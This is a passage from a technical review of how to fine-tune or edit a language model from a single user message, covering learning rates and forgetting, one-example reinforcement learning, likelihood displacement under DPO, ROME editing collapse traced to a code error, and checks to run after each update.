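In the toy model, raising the weather question to a given probability has the same side effect whatever the step size. The numbers that describe each prompt are fixed, so the quotation's log-odds always move 0.6 times as far as the weather question's. In a real network, training also changes the internal representations, which are the numbers the network computes from a prompt and uses to choose its answer.

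Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied how the learning rate affects this change. They finetuned four models with about a billion parameters each on a large set of assistant conversations, then tested them on six benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense. Among models that reached the same training loss, those trained at higher learning rates lost more on the benchmarks, and their internal representations moved further from the original ones.

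To find out why, Rofin and colleagues looked at what happened partway along individual gradient steps. The change in representations grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the step, but each further part of the step reduced the loss by less. If the loss follows a parabola and a full step reaches the bottom, half a step gives 75% of the loss reduction and 50% of the change in representations. Small steps therefore reach the same loss with less total change in representations.

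Most of the difference between learning rates appeared early in training, which is relevant to a single-message update because it may consist only of early steps. Applying the finding to such an update is still an extrapolation, because Rofin and colleagues used batches of 256 different conversations and trained for up to 30,000 steps. They also compared models by training loss, not by performance on new conversations, and say they can't recommend a particular balance between learning and forgetting.

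How much a model forgets also depends on its earlier training. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that models saved after this reduction forgot more under the same finetuning. These models are also more sensitive to small changes in their weights. To test whether the lower rate causes this sensitivity, the researchers continued one model's pretraining for 2,000 steps with and without lowering the rate, but the two runs gave similar results. They suspect that the test was too short or that the change of dataset affected it.

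*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from low learning rates in finetuning, in much smaller models with 6 million parameters. The models trained on English and then on Spanish until they reached a set loss. Lower finetuning rates preserved more English, but each further reduction helped less. Replay, which mixes in old training data, allowed a high rate with little forgetting, so the model learned Spanish in far fewer steps.

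Very small steps also have a drawback. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that a fixed small learning rate severely reduced performance on the new task. It proposes FINCH, which takes smaller steps when the loss on the current batch is high and larger ones as it falls. This rule needs care when the training data are 64 versions of one request, because the loss also falls when the model has merely memorized the wording.

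A developer updating a model from one message should therefore start with a low learning rate and check every few steps whether the model follows the request on new prompts. Once it does, further steps help little and can still change other answers. If the model has learned the training sentences but does not follow the request on new prompts, more steps on the same sentences are unlikely to help, as O'Neill and colleagues found with repeated statements.

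### Reinforcement learning on one math problem

Thousands of steps on one example can also improve a model's answers to other questions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Here, an attempt received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise.

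Training on one geometry problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

The model was answering the training problem correctly almost every time before step 100, but its average benchmark score rose by another 9.9 percentage points between steps 500 and 2,000. With a different problem, about the wind pressure on a sail, the score rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. After about 1,400 steps, the model's reasoning on the sail problem became garbled multilingual text that still contained the correct calculation, yet its answers to the test problems remained readable and accurate.

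Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem, which is even less varied than 64 paraphrases, but their method differed from SFT in the answers it trained on. SFT pushes the model toward the same target text every time, so the side effects of that text's wording accumulate. Wang and colleagues' model wrote eight new attempts for each copy, or 1,024 per step. The attempts took different routes to the answer, and the reward depended only on the result, so no single wording was always the target.

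The training method, GRPO, also compares the attempts within each group of eight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six attempts are right and two are wrong, each right one gets a weight of about +0.58 and each wrong one gets about −1.73. If all eight are right, every weight is zero and the group contributes nothing to this part of the loss.

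This helps explain how the model can keep learning after it has apparently solved the problem. If each attempt has a 99% chance of being right, about 8% of the groups, or roughly ten of the 128 at each step, still contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues also added a loss term that rewards varied output. Without it, the model improved little after step 150. Training on the model's own text may also keep it closer to its earlier behavior, which tends to limit forgetting.

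Much of the evidence supports the objection that the training only brought out an ability the model already had. Before training, the model was already likely to do every step of the sail problem correctly except the last, and 57.8% of its attempts ended in 12.7, which is more accurate than the stored answer of 12.8. After training on that problem, which is about wind pressure and contains no number theory, the model's accuracy on number theory rose from 24.2% to 79.0%.

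Wang and colleagues also trained the model with the variety term alone and no reward for correct answers. After 20 steps, its MATH500 score had risen by 27.4 points to 63.4%. Ordinary training on the sail problem raised the score by 38.0 points at its best stage. Part of the improvement came from fixing the format of the answers, since the original model sometimes gave no final answer. Training on the sail problem helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct much less, raising its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%.

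The objection is therefore largely right, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was "already buried in the base model". But the reward also contributed, adding about ten points beyond the variety term, and training on the sail problem clearly improved the score beyond the gain from correct formatting. When the researchers replaced the problem's stored answer with 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, the score reached only 57.0%.

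The results also provide little evidence about whether the training damages unrelated abilities. Outside mathematics, the researchers tested two sets of science questions, and accuracy on the easier set rose from 48.0% to 55.8% after training on the geometry problem. They did not report tests of French or creative writing. The training also took a lot of computation, with more than 1.4 million attempts at a single problem (1,400 steps of 1,024 attempts each).

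Some user preferences resemble the math problem because the model already has the ability it needs. A model whose user prefers Celsius can already convert temperatures and write "°C", and only has to do so more often. A developer could reward answers that use Celsius, but a simple check for "°C" would also reward the model for converting a temperature inside a quotation, so the reward would also have to check whether the preference applies.

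New facts are less suitable. A model that has never learned the name of the cat in *Rising Damp* is unlikely to guess "Vienna" in any of its attempts. If every attempt earns zero reward, comparing the attempts within each group teaches the model nothing.

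## Training on a single preference pair

Wang and colleagues could train on one math problem because a program can mark each attempt right or wrong. A user's preference instead ranks one answer above another, such as an answer in Celsius above the same answer in Fahrenheit. A preference pair is a prompt with a better and a worse answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model directly on preference pairs. It takes less computation than reinforcement learning because it needs no separate model to score answers. However, it can make the preferred answer less likely, sometimes shifting probability to an answer with the opposite meaning.

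### What the DPO loss measures

Let x be the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β · m), where m = log [p(y₊ | x) / p_ref(y₊ | x)] − log [p(y₋ | x) / p_ref(y₋ | x)]

Here p is a probability under the model in training, and p_ref is the same probability under the reference model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant, often 0.1. The margin m is the increase in the preferred answer's log-probability since training began, minus the increase in the rejected answer's. It starts at zero, where the loss is log 2 (about 0.69), and the loss falls as m grows.

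The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. A model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.85 and the rejected one 0.05 has the same loss as a model that gives them 0.0085 and 0.0005, but the second model would give some other answer 99% of the time. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a model with the lowest possible DPO loss keeps that loss if both probabilities shrink by the same factor, wherever the freed probability goes. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also notes that both answers can lose probability while their ratio improves.

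The gradient also shrinks slowly. Its size is proportional to 1 − σ(βm), which starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, this factor is still 0.27 after the ratio has grown 22,000-fold, so a developer who keeps taking steps on one pair will keep changing the weights long after the model has learned which answer is better.

### A hundred steps on one prompt

Researchers had already seen preferred answers lose probability during DPO, and had attributed this to factors such as long answers or many training examples. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) removed both factors in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement, and each answer was a single token. They first used SFT to teach the models to give the preferred tokens, then took 100 DPO steps on one prompt.

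| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; also Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly spellings of "yes" |

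Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the loss improves but the preferred answer becomes less likely. The first result in the table is harmless, because a user would hardly notice a change from "Yes" to "yes". They call the last result catastrophic, because a model trained to say "No" instead of "Never" switched to "Yes".

Each pair was run on ten randomly chosen prompts. The results include only runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable training does not explain them. However, the figures show the largest drop between any two steps, which may be larger than the drop by the end of training. Skipping the SFT stage, or replacing DPO with a related loss called IPO, gave similar results.

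### How "Yes" can gain from a comparison of "No" and "Never"

The last internal representation the model computes before choosing a token is a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, called its unembedding. The dot product of the two lists is the token's score, which determines its probability. To widen the gap between the scores of No and Never, training moves the hidden state in the direction of No's unembedding minus Never's.

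A small example shows where this can lead. Suppose the unembeddings have only two numbers each:

- No is (−1, 2).
- Never is (−2, 2).
- Yes is (2, 0).

The model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for No, 0.05 for Never and 0.10 for Yes. Subtracting the vector for Never from the vector for No gives (1, 0). The 2 that they share cancels out, leaving a direction that points toward Yes. If the hidden state moves by 1 in this direction, the scores change by −1 for No, −2 for Never and +2 for Yes, and the probabilities become about 0.30, 0.01 and 0.70. The DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644 because No is now 46 times as likely as Never, up from 17 times, but the model now usually outputs Yes.

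Razin and colleagues found that, for every model and pair they tested, most of the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings was at right angles to the preferred token's unembedding. An update along that difference can therefore raise the probability of unrelated or opposite words more than that of the preferred one.

The example leaves out the training of the unembeddings, which pushes the preferred token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that this probability can't fall if the hidden state is frozen. In the example, the upward push would outweigh the fall if the unembeddings and the hidden state had the same learning rate. In a real network, billions of weights in earlier layers also move the hidden state, and the preferred token's probability still fell in the experiments. An update through a LoRA adapter that leaves the unembeddings frozen would not have this upward push.

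For longer answers, the model computes a new hidden state before each token, and these states matter too. Razin and colleagues combine them in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H₊ is the sum of the hidden states used to predict the tokens of the preferred answer, and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer, then

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. If the vectors H₊ and H₋ have equal length, the score reaches its maximum of zero when they are identical. The score can't predict the fall for one-token answers, because both answers start from the same hidden state, which makes the score always zero.

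To test the score, the researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by score and trained models separately on five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in low-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict these losses.

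### One step compared with a hundred

Kim and colleagues found that the model behaved much better when they took only one gradient step on one pair. They used 64 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a contrasting rejected answer from GPT-4o, and started from the same weights each time. The preferred answer generally became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while an unrelated answer to the same prompt barely changed. A light rewording of the preferred answer also became more likely.

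The first-order influence formula shows when a single step fails. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the weights in the direction g₊ − g₋, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

g₊ · g₊ − g₊ · g₋

The preferred answer loses probability if g₊ · g₋ is larger than g₊ · g₊. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and g₋ to be longer than g₊. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this dependence of each answer on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". In the example above, if we consider only the hidden state, g₊ · g₊ is 0.10 and g₊ · g₋ is 0.35, so "No" loses probability from the first step.

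When a preferred answer is already almost certain, its gradient is small. Llama's "Yes" had a probability of 0.99 after SFT, which left it exposed to this effect. GPT-4o's long answers were probably much less likely under the model that Kim and colleagues trained, and the two answers in each pair were deliberately contrasting. Both differences make the preferred answer's probability more likely to rise.

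The number of steps matters as well. Suppose the small model starts out favoring Never, as it might if a user has just corrected it:

| Distance moved by the hidden state | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 75.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 51.8% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 18.6% | 67.8% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |

The preferred answer, "No", gains probability at first because the rejected answer, "Never", has a lot to lose, but "Yes" eventually takes nearly all the probability. A test after one small step would miss this displacement and show DPO working as intended. Even in the early stage, "Yes" gains much faster than "No", so a developer should read what the model writes as well as track the preferred answer's probability.

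The two experiments each trained on a single pair, so other examples in the batch can't explain why their results differ. But training on several pairs at once can also cause displacement. When Kim and colleagues took one step on all 64 pairs together, many preferred answers became less likely. They attribute this to pairs with related meanings affecting one another. The combined step may also have been larger, because the formula they give adds the 64 gradients without averaging them.

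### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy adds an SFT term, −λ log p(y₊ | x), to the DPO loss, where λ sets its weight. This term always pushes the preferred answer's probability up. In the first No and Never example, with β = 0.1 and only the hidden state moving, a λ above about 0.12 would keep that probability from falling at first.

Razin and colleagues tried this SFT term while training two chat models to refuse harmful requests. The models generated both answers in each pair, and for more than 70% of prompts both were refusals. Ordinary DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding the SFT term prevented the drop, but the best of the three λ values they tried was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma-2B-IT. A developer with a single pair has no spare data for choosing λ.

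Removing pairs whose two responses were too similar raised refusal rates more than adding the SFT term did. The filter kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. The full training set had about 370 pairs, so 5% is about 18. When an update uses a single message, the filter can only keep the one pair or leave nothing to train on.

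A third approach, *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), changes the loss by multiplying the rejected answer's part of the margin by a factor between 0 and 1. This reduces how much training against the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the preferred one. With Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, it raised the probability of preferred answers but reduced their margin over rejected ones. Yang, Jiang and colleagues recommend a factor close to 1 to keep most of the margin. In the first No and Never example, the factor would have to be below 0.29 to stop the probability of No from falling, so a factor close to 1 might be too high for a pair of very similar answers.

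*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* suggests setting the weights on the preferred and rejected answers from the lengths of their gradients. To first order, this makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Measuring both gradients is practical when there is only one pair, but other answers could still become more likely because the guarantee doesn't cover them.

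Researchers are still working on displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for methods like DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes DPO's measure of distance from the reference model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two models can improve the DPO objective equally yet distribute the remaining probability very differently.

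### Pairs made from a user's edit

A user who edits a model's draft creates a preference pair without extra work, with the edited version preferred and the draft rejected. Suppose the model writes "Bake the loaf at 425 °F for 35 minutes, then let it cool" and the user changes only the temperature, to 220 °C. Both versions begin with "Bake the loaf at", so the probability of those words cancels out of the DPO loss. Training could therefore make those words less likely without changing the loss. The words after the temperature nearly cancel too, so almost all of the training signal comes from the temperature, and the loss does little to preserve the rest of the sentence.

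Kim and colleagues found that when a preferred answer becomes more likely, close rewordings of it do too. In an edited pair, the rejected answer is a close rewording, so DPO has to make it less likely while raising the preferred one. Such a pair also tends to have a CHES score near zero, since H₊ and H₋ are almost the same. Shortening a draft may be riskier than other edits, because Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer. Their edit-distance result means that a light edit does not always cause displacement, so the CHES score is a better guide to the risk than the number of changed words.

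Standard datasets contain pairs whose two answers are identical or nearly so. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found one in UltraFeedback where the preferred answer was "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one was "Dan got coke out of the cooler." In another pair, both answers were "Female.", which gives DPO no gradient. With Llama 3-8B, the two answers' gradients had a positive dot product in 71.4% of the test pairs.

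Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on edits from a simulated user, played by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. One version of the user corrected everything it disliked, and another corrected only some of it each time. The researchers then measured how much a thorough user would have to edit the trained model's answers, relative to their length. Lower numbers are better:

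| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

With thorough edits to summaries, DPO alone produced worse summaries than no training, and adding the SFT term gave the best result. With partial edits to emails, the SFT term removed nearly all of DPO's benefit, possibly because a partly corrected email is better than the draft but still a poor target to imitate. Misra and colleagues suggest that their choice of λ may also have contributed.

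Both methods that used DPO tended to produce models that repeated text until they reached the length limit, even after the researchers tried many settings. The researchers had to cut off the repetition before scoring the answers. Displacement could cause the repetition, but they did not track the probabilities that would confirm it. The experiment also used thousands of edits, so it shows that edited pairs can be hard to train on, but not what would happen after training on a single pair.

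Work on individual users often avoids edited pairs. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write several answers to a prompt, scores each for how well it suits the user, and chooses pairs partly by the difference in score. It reports better matches to users' styles than standard DPO. To reduce computation, the paper assumes that the gradients of different answers are nearly at right angles, so that g₊ · g₋ is about zero and a small step on one pair always makes the preferred answer more likely. This assumption is more plausible for separately written answers than for a draft and a lightly edited version of it.

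*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses differences between users as the contrast for training, and finds that this works less well where their preferences overlap. For example, if a user asks for Celsius, an answer written for someone else may also use Celsius, and training against that answer would work against the user's request.

Separately written answers also differ in ways unrelated to the request. If the Celsius answer happens to be shorter and friendlier than the Fahrenheit one, DPO also trains the model to be brief and friendly. An edited pair isolates the change the user wanted much better, but the similarity between its two answers also increases the risk of displacement.

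## When one update breaks the whole model

Displacement damages particular answers, but a single update can also leave a model unable to perform any task. The best-documented cases come from model editing, which changes a fact by directly altering a small part of the weights instead of training on text.

### How ROME edits a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a widely used method that treats a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. The layer's first matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the internal representation of a token into a vector k, the key. The second matrix, W, turns the key into the value, v = Wk, which the model adds to its representation of the token. For example, the key for "Space Needle" might retrieve a value that makes "Seattle" more likely later in the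 sentence.

To find the layers that matter, the researchers added noise to the subject of a sentence, so that GPT-2-XL lost the answer, and then restored its internal states one at a time. At the last token of the subject, the middle feed-forward layers did much more than the attention layers to bring the right answer back. ROME edits one of these layers in three steps:

1. The model reads the subject after 50 short random prefixes, and ROME averages the resulting keys to get k\*.
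2. Gradient descent searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". No weights change yet.
3. ROME replaces W with a new matrix W′:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · uᵀ / (uᵀk\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

The matrix C describes how keys are usually distributed, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. W′k\* equals v\*, so the subject now retrieves the new value. For any other key k, the output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by uᵀk / uᵀk\*. This multiplier is normally small for unrelated keys, but it becomes large if uᵀk\* is close to zero.

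### Collapse after one edit

In January 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli reported in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that some ROME edits broke a model even when they were the first edit made to it. They called these "disabling edits". A month later, Yang and colleagues gave the first systematic account. They applied each of the 21,919 false statements in the CounterFact dataset as a separate edit to the original GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B.

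Perplexity rose above 1,000 after 77 of the edits to GPT-2-XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama 2. One of the damaging edits changed the creator of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM. The table compares each original model with its worst edited version on PIQA (choosing between two solutions to an everyday problem), HellaSwag (choosing among four endings) and LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word).

| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
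|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2-XL, original | 68 | 70.8% | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-2-XL, edited | 179,838 | 52.7% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-J, original | 50 | 75.4% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-J, edited | 184,391 | 51.9% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 37 | 78.5% | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, edited | 7,751 | 50.9% | 26.1% | 0.1% |

In a separate test of perplexity as a measure, a single edit raised Llama 2's perplexity to 9,613. Fewer than 0.4% of the CounterFact edits caused collapse in each model, and ROME caused none on ZsRE, the other dataset tested.

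### Why a locality test missed it and perplexity did not

Researchers had been checking the locality of edits by asking the edited model a few unrelated questions. One edit to GPT-2-XL, which changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, got a perfect locality score of 1, but the edited model had a perplexity of 6,275 and scored 54.6% on PIQA, close to chance. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, scored 0 for locality but left perplexity at 68 and the PIQA score at 70.8%.

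Yang and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. The test samples too few questions, and each asks only for a short completion, which a badly damaged model can still get right. Averaging also hides the problem, because if 85 of 21,919 edits each destroy the model, the average score over all edits can fall by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Perplexity is more sensitive because it uses the probability of every token in a passage, so damage to the model's general ability to predict text raises it directly. Yang and colleagues produced versions of each model with 23 levels of perplexity and found that higher perplexity went with lower benchmark scores. Samples of 50, 1,000 and 10,000 sentences gave nearly the same correlation. A small sample is enough to detect collapse because the change is so large, but it may miss a smaller loss, such as the model becoming slightly worse at French.

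Their perplexity threshold of 1,000 is much too high for judging whether an updated model is usable. After 107 edits to ordinary facts with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, Llama 2 had a perplexity of only 99.8, but its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%.

### The error in the code

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the collapses to a mismatch between ROME's formula and its published code. The formula uses the averaged key k\* throughout. The code used k\* to compute u, but used the key from the unprefixed prompt in the correction and the denominator.

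This mistake is easy to miss because the edited matrix still returns exactly v\* for the bare prompt, so the edit appears to work no matter how much it changes the output for other keys.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT-2-XL the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits but 0.04 for edits that caused collapse. If uᵀk is 0.5 for an unrelated key, an edit with the first denominator changes that key's output by about 5% of the correction, while an edit with the second changes it by 12.5 times the correction.

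They also found why only some subjects triggered the error. In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the internal representation of a prompt's first token differs sharply from those of later tokens. Nearly all the damaging edits had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft". The bare key therefore came from a first token and the prefixed keys from later ones, so the two barely overlapped. Llama 2 avoids this because its software adds a marker before the text. When the researchers removed the marker, Llama 2 collapsed on such subjects too. Its 21 collapses with the marker in place involved subjects ending in a period, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

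Using the averaged key everywhere prevented the collapses. Among the edits that had damaged GPT-2-XL, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 71. However, only 5% of those edits succeeded, compared with more than 90% of normal edits, because the test prompts still produced the unusual first-token key. Adding a random prefix to the prompts raised success to 100%, but only 17% of the edits worked when the prompts were reworded. For these subjects, the repair mostly produced a failed edit instead of a broken model, which is much better.

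Collapse from one ROME edit was therefore largely due to a software error, so it is weak evidence that learning one fact is inherently dangerous. It does show that a bad change to a single matrix can disable a model even when the model still passes the test for the new fact.

### Damage that builds up over many edits

The repaired ROME allowed longer series of edits. After 5,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 97.9% of the facts, compared with 62.4% with the original code. But Gupta and colleagues found that general performance still declined and the changes to the weights still grew.

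One reason is that edits tend to enlarge the matrix. Let ‖W‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared weights, known as its norm. If C is left out of ROME's formula, one edit gives

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v\*‖² − ‖Wk\*‖²) / ‖k\*‖²

The norm grows whenever the new value vector is longer than the one it replaces. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) predicts that the squared norm grows exponentially over a series of such edits, and its measurements fit that prediction.

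*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) measured this growth in Llama 3 8B over 10,000 edits and found that the norms of the edited matrices rose more than tenfold with MEMIT. The researchers think the edited layers' larger outputs outweigh information from the rest of the model. This may not hold for every editing method, because *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that average activations in GPT-2-XL shrank after ROME edits, even as the weights grew.

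Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues also found that editing methods make a model unnaturally confident in new facts. Llama 3 assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it already knew, but 0.99 to facts edited with a batched version of ROME. Their method, ENCORE, stops searching for v\* once the new answer is the most probable in every context used for the search, and penalizes growth of the matrix. It made 10,000 edits without lowering the model's average score on six general tasks.

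*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an editing method of the same name that is designed to leave existing knowledge untouched. The method collects keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and restricts each change Δ to a layer's weights so that ΔK₀ = 0, which means Δ lies in the null space of K₀. The layer's output for those keys then stays the same, however large Δ is. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's success rate was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT.

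The guarantee is only approximate in practice. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the 100,000 keys usually cover every direction to some degree, so no edit can satisfy the condition exactly without leaving the weights unchanged. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions that the keys barely cover as unused. Each edit disturbs the old outputs slightly, and over 2,000 edits this disturbance was often larger than MEMIT's. BetaEdit restores a penalty for changing old outputs and protects earlier edits. Liu and colleagues report that it still works after 10,000 edits.

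An independent test by Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit**"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's success rates at 2,000 edits but found clear limits:

- After 5,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one only about half the time in all four models tested. GPT-J had recovered to 98% by 10,000 edits, which the researchers could not explain.
- Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits.
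- The method failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently.
- Edited models wrote incoherent text even when the probability-based scores matched the original results. The researchers could not tell whether the edits or the software caused this.

Researchers later tried other ways to keep editing stable. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes EvoEdit, which lets the null space change as edits accumulate. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) protects the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, and tests this over 20,000 edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *More Edits, More Stable* that the editing methods that last longest all rescale the gradients used for each edit with running statistics from earlier edits. Removing this step caused immediate collapse.

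### Editing compared with simpler methods

Most of these tests use CounterFact, whose statements are artificial. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more realistic test, WikiBigEdit, built from 506,035 questions about facts that changed or first appeared in Wikidata, a public database, between February and July 2024. The paper uses five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

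In tests on Llama 2, ROME, its repaired version and MEMIT all collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps edited weights separate from the originals, avoided collapse, but its accuracy fell back to the original model's level within 10,000 updates.

Two simpler methods did better. One stored the questions and answers as text and placed the two closest matches in the prompt. It was nearly perfect on the stored questions and reached 78.6% on rewordings, while taking at most twice as long to run. It helped little with questions that required combining two facts. The other method finetuned a rank-4 LoRA adapter on each batch of new facts. This beat the editors on average, and partially merging the adapter weights after each batch made it more stable over the full series. Higher ranks were unstable and failed catastrophically on Mistral.

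The comparison did not include AlphaEdit or its successors, and the LoRA adapter had the advantage of training on at least 26,000 varied facts at a time. The result for stored text is more relevant to a single user's message than the result for LoRA.

### How far this applies to finetuning

ROME's coding error has no direct counterpart in finetuning with Adam, which moves a weight by at most several times the learning rate in one step. A finetuned model is more likely to break because the learning rate is too high or because it trains for many steps on repeated text.

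Yang and colleagues tested finetuning with a limit on how far each weight could move. After Llama 2 learned 107 ordinary CounterFact statements this way, one after another, its perplexity was 2,170 and its LAMBADA score had fallen from 68.1% to 0.02%. Finetuning on the 107 statements that had caused collapse with ROME gave almost the same perplexity, 2,120. Finetuning therefore caused collapse whether or not the subjects were unusual, whereas ROME left perplexity at 37.5 after the ordinary statements. Gupta and colleagues found that finetuning without a limit on the weight changes degraded their models immediately.

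The learning rates that damaged Lin and colleagues' model fit this pattern. So does the one run that collapsed in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, a distillation run on repeated statements. Other runs on repeated statements did not collapse, so repetition is a risk factor but does not guarantee collapse. None of these experiments measured how often a single finetuning update from one message causes collapse.

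### Checks after each update

Detecting collapse takes little compute, so a system can test an updated model before any user sees it. The cutoffs suggested here are rough and would need adjusting for each model.

1. **Save the old weights.** With LoRA, the system can keep the new adapter separate until it passes the other checks.
2. **Measure the weight change.** In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, disabling edits moved the edited layer about 400 times as far as normal ones. A change far larger than those from earlier successful updates is a reason to stop.
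3. **Compare perplexity.** The system should use the same 50 to 1,000 sentences before and after the update. They should cover the languages and kinds of text that users need, including code. A doubling of perplexity would be a reasonable point at which to reject the update, and would have caught the damage from MEMIT that a threshold of 1,000 missed.
4. **Run a short benchmark.** With 200 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a fall to chance, but not a loss of one or two points.
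5. **Read some output.** Gupta and colleagues generated ten passages and calculated the entropy of their words, which is zero if the model repeats a single word. A low value signals repetition. A person or another model should also read a few passages, because a collapsed model can write varied nonsense.
6. **Roll back if any check fails.** The system can then retry with a lower learning rate, fewer steps or more varied examples, or save the user's request as a note.

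For the Celsius request, the perplexity sentences and benchmark questions should not mention temperatures, since the update is supposed to change how the model writes them. Separate prompts should test whether the model follows the request.

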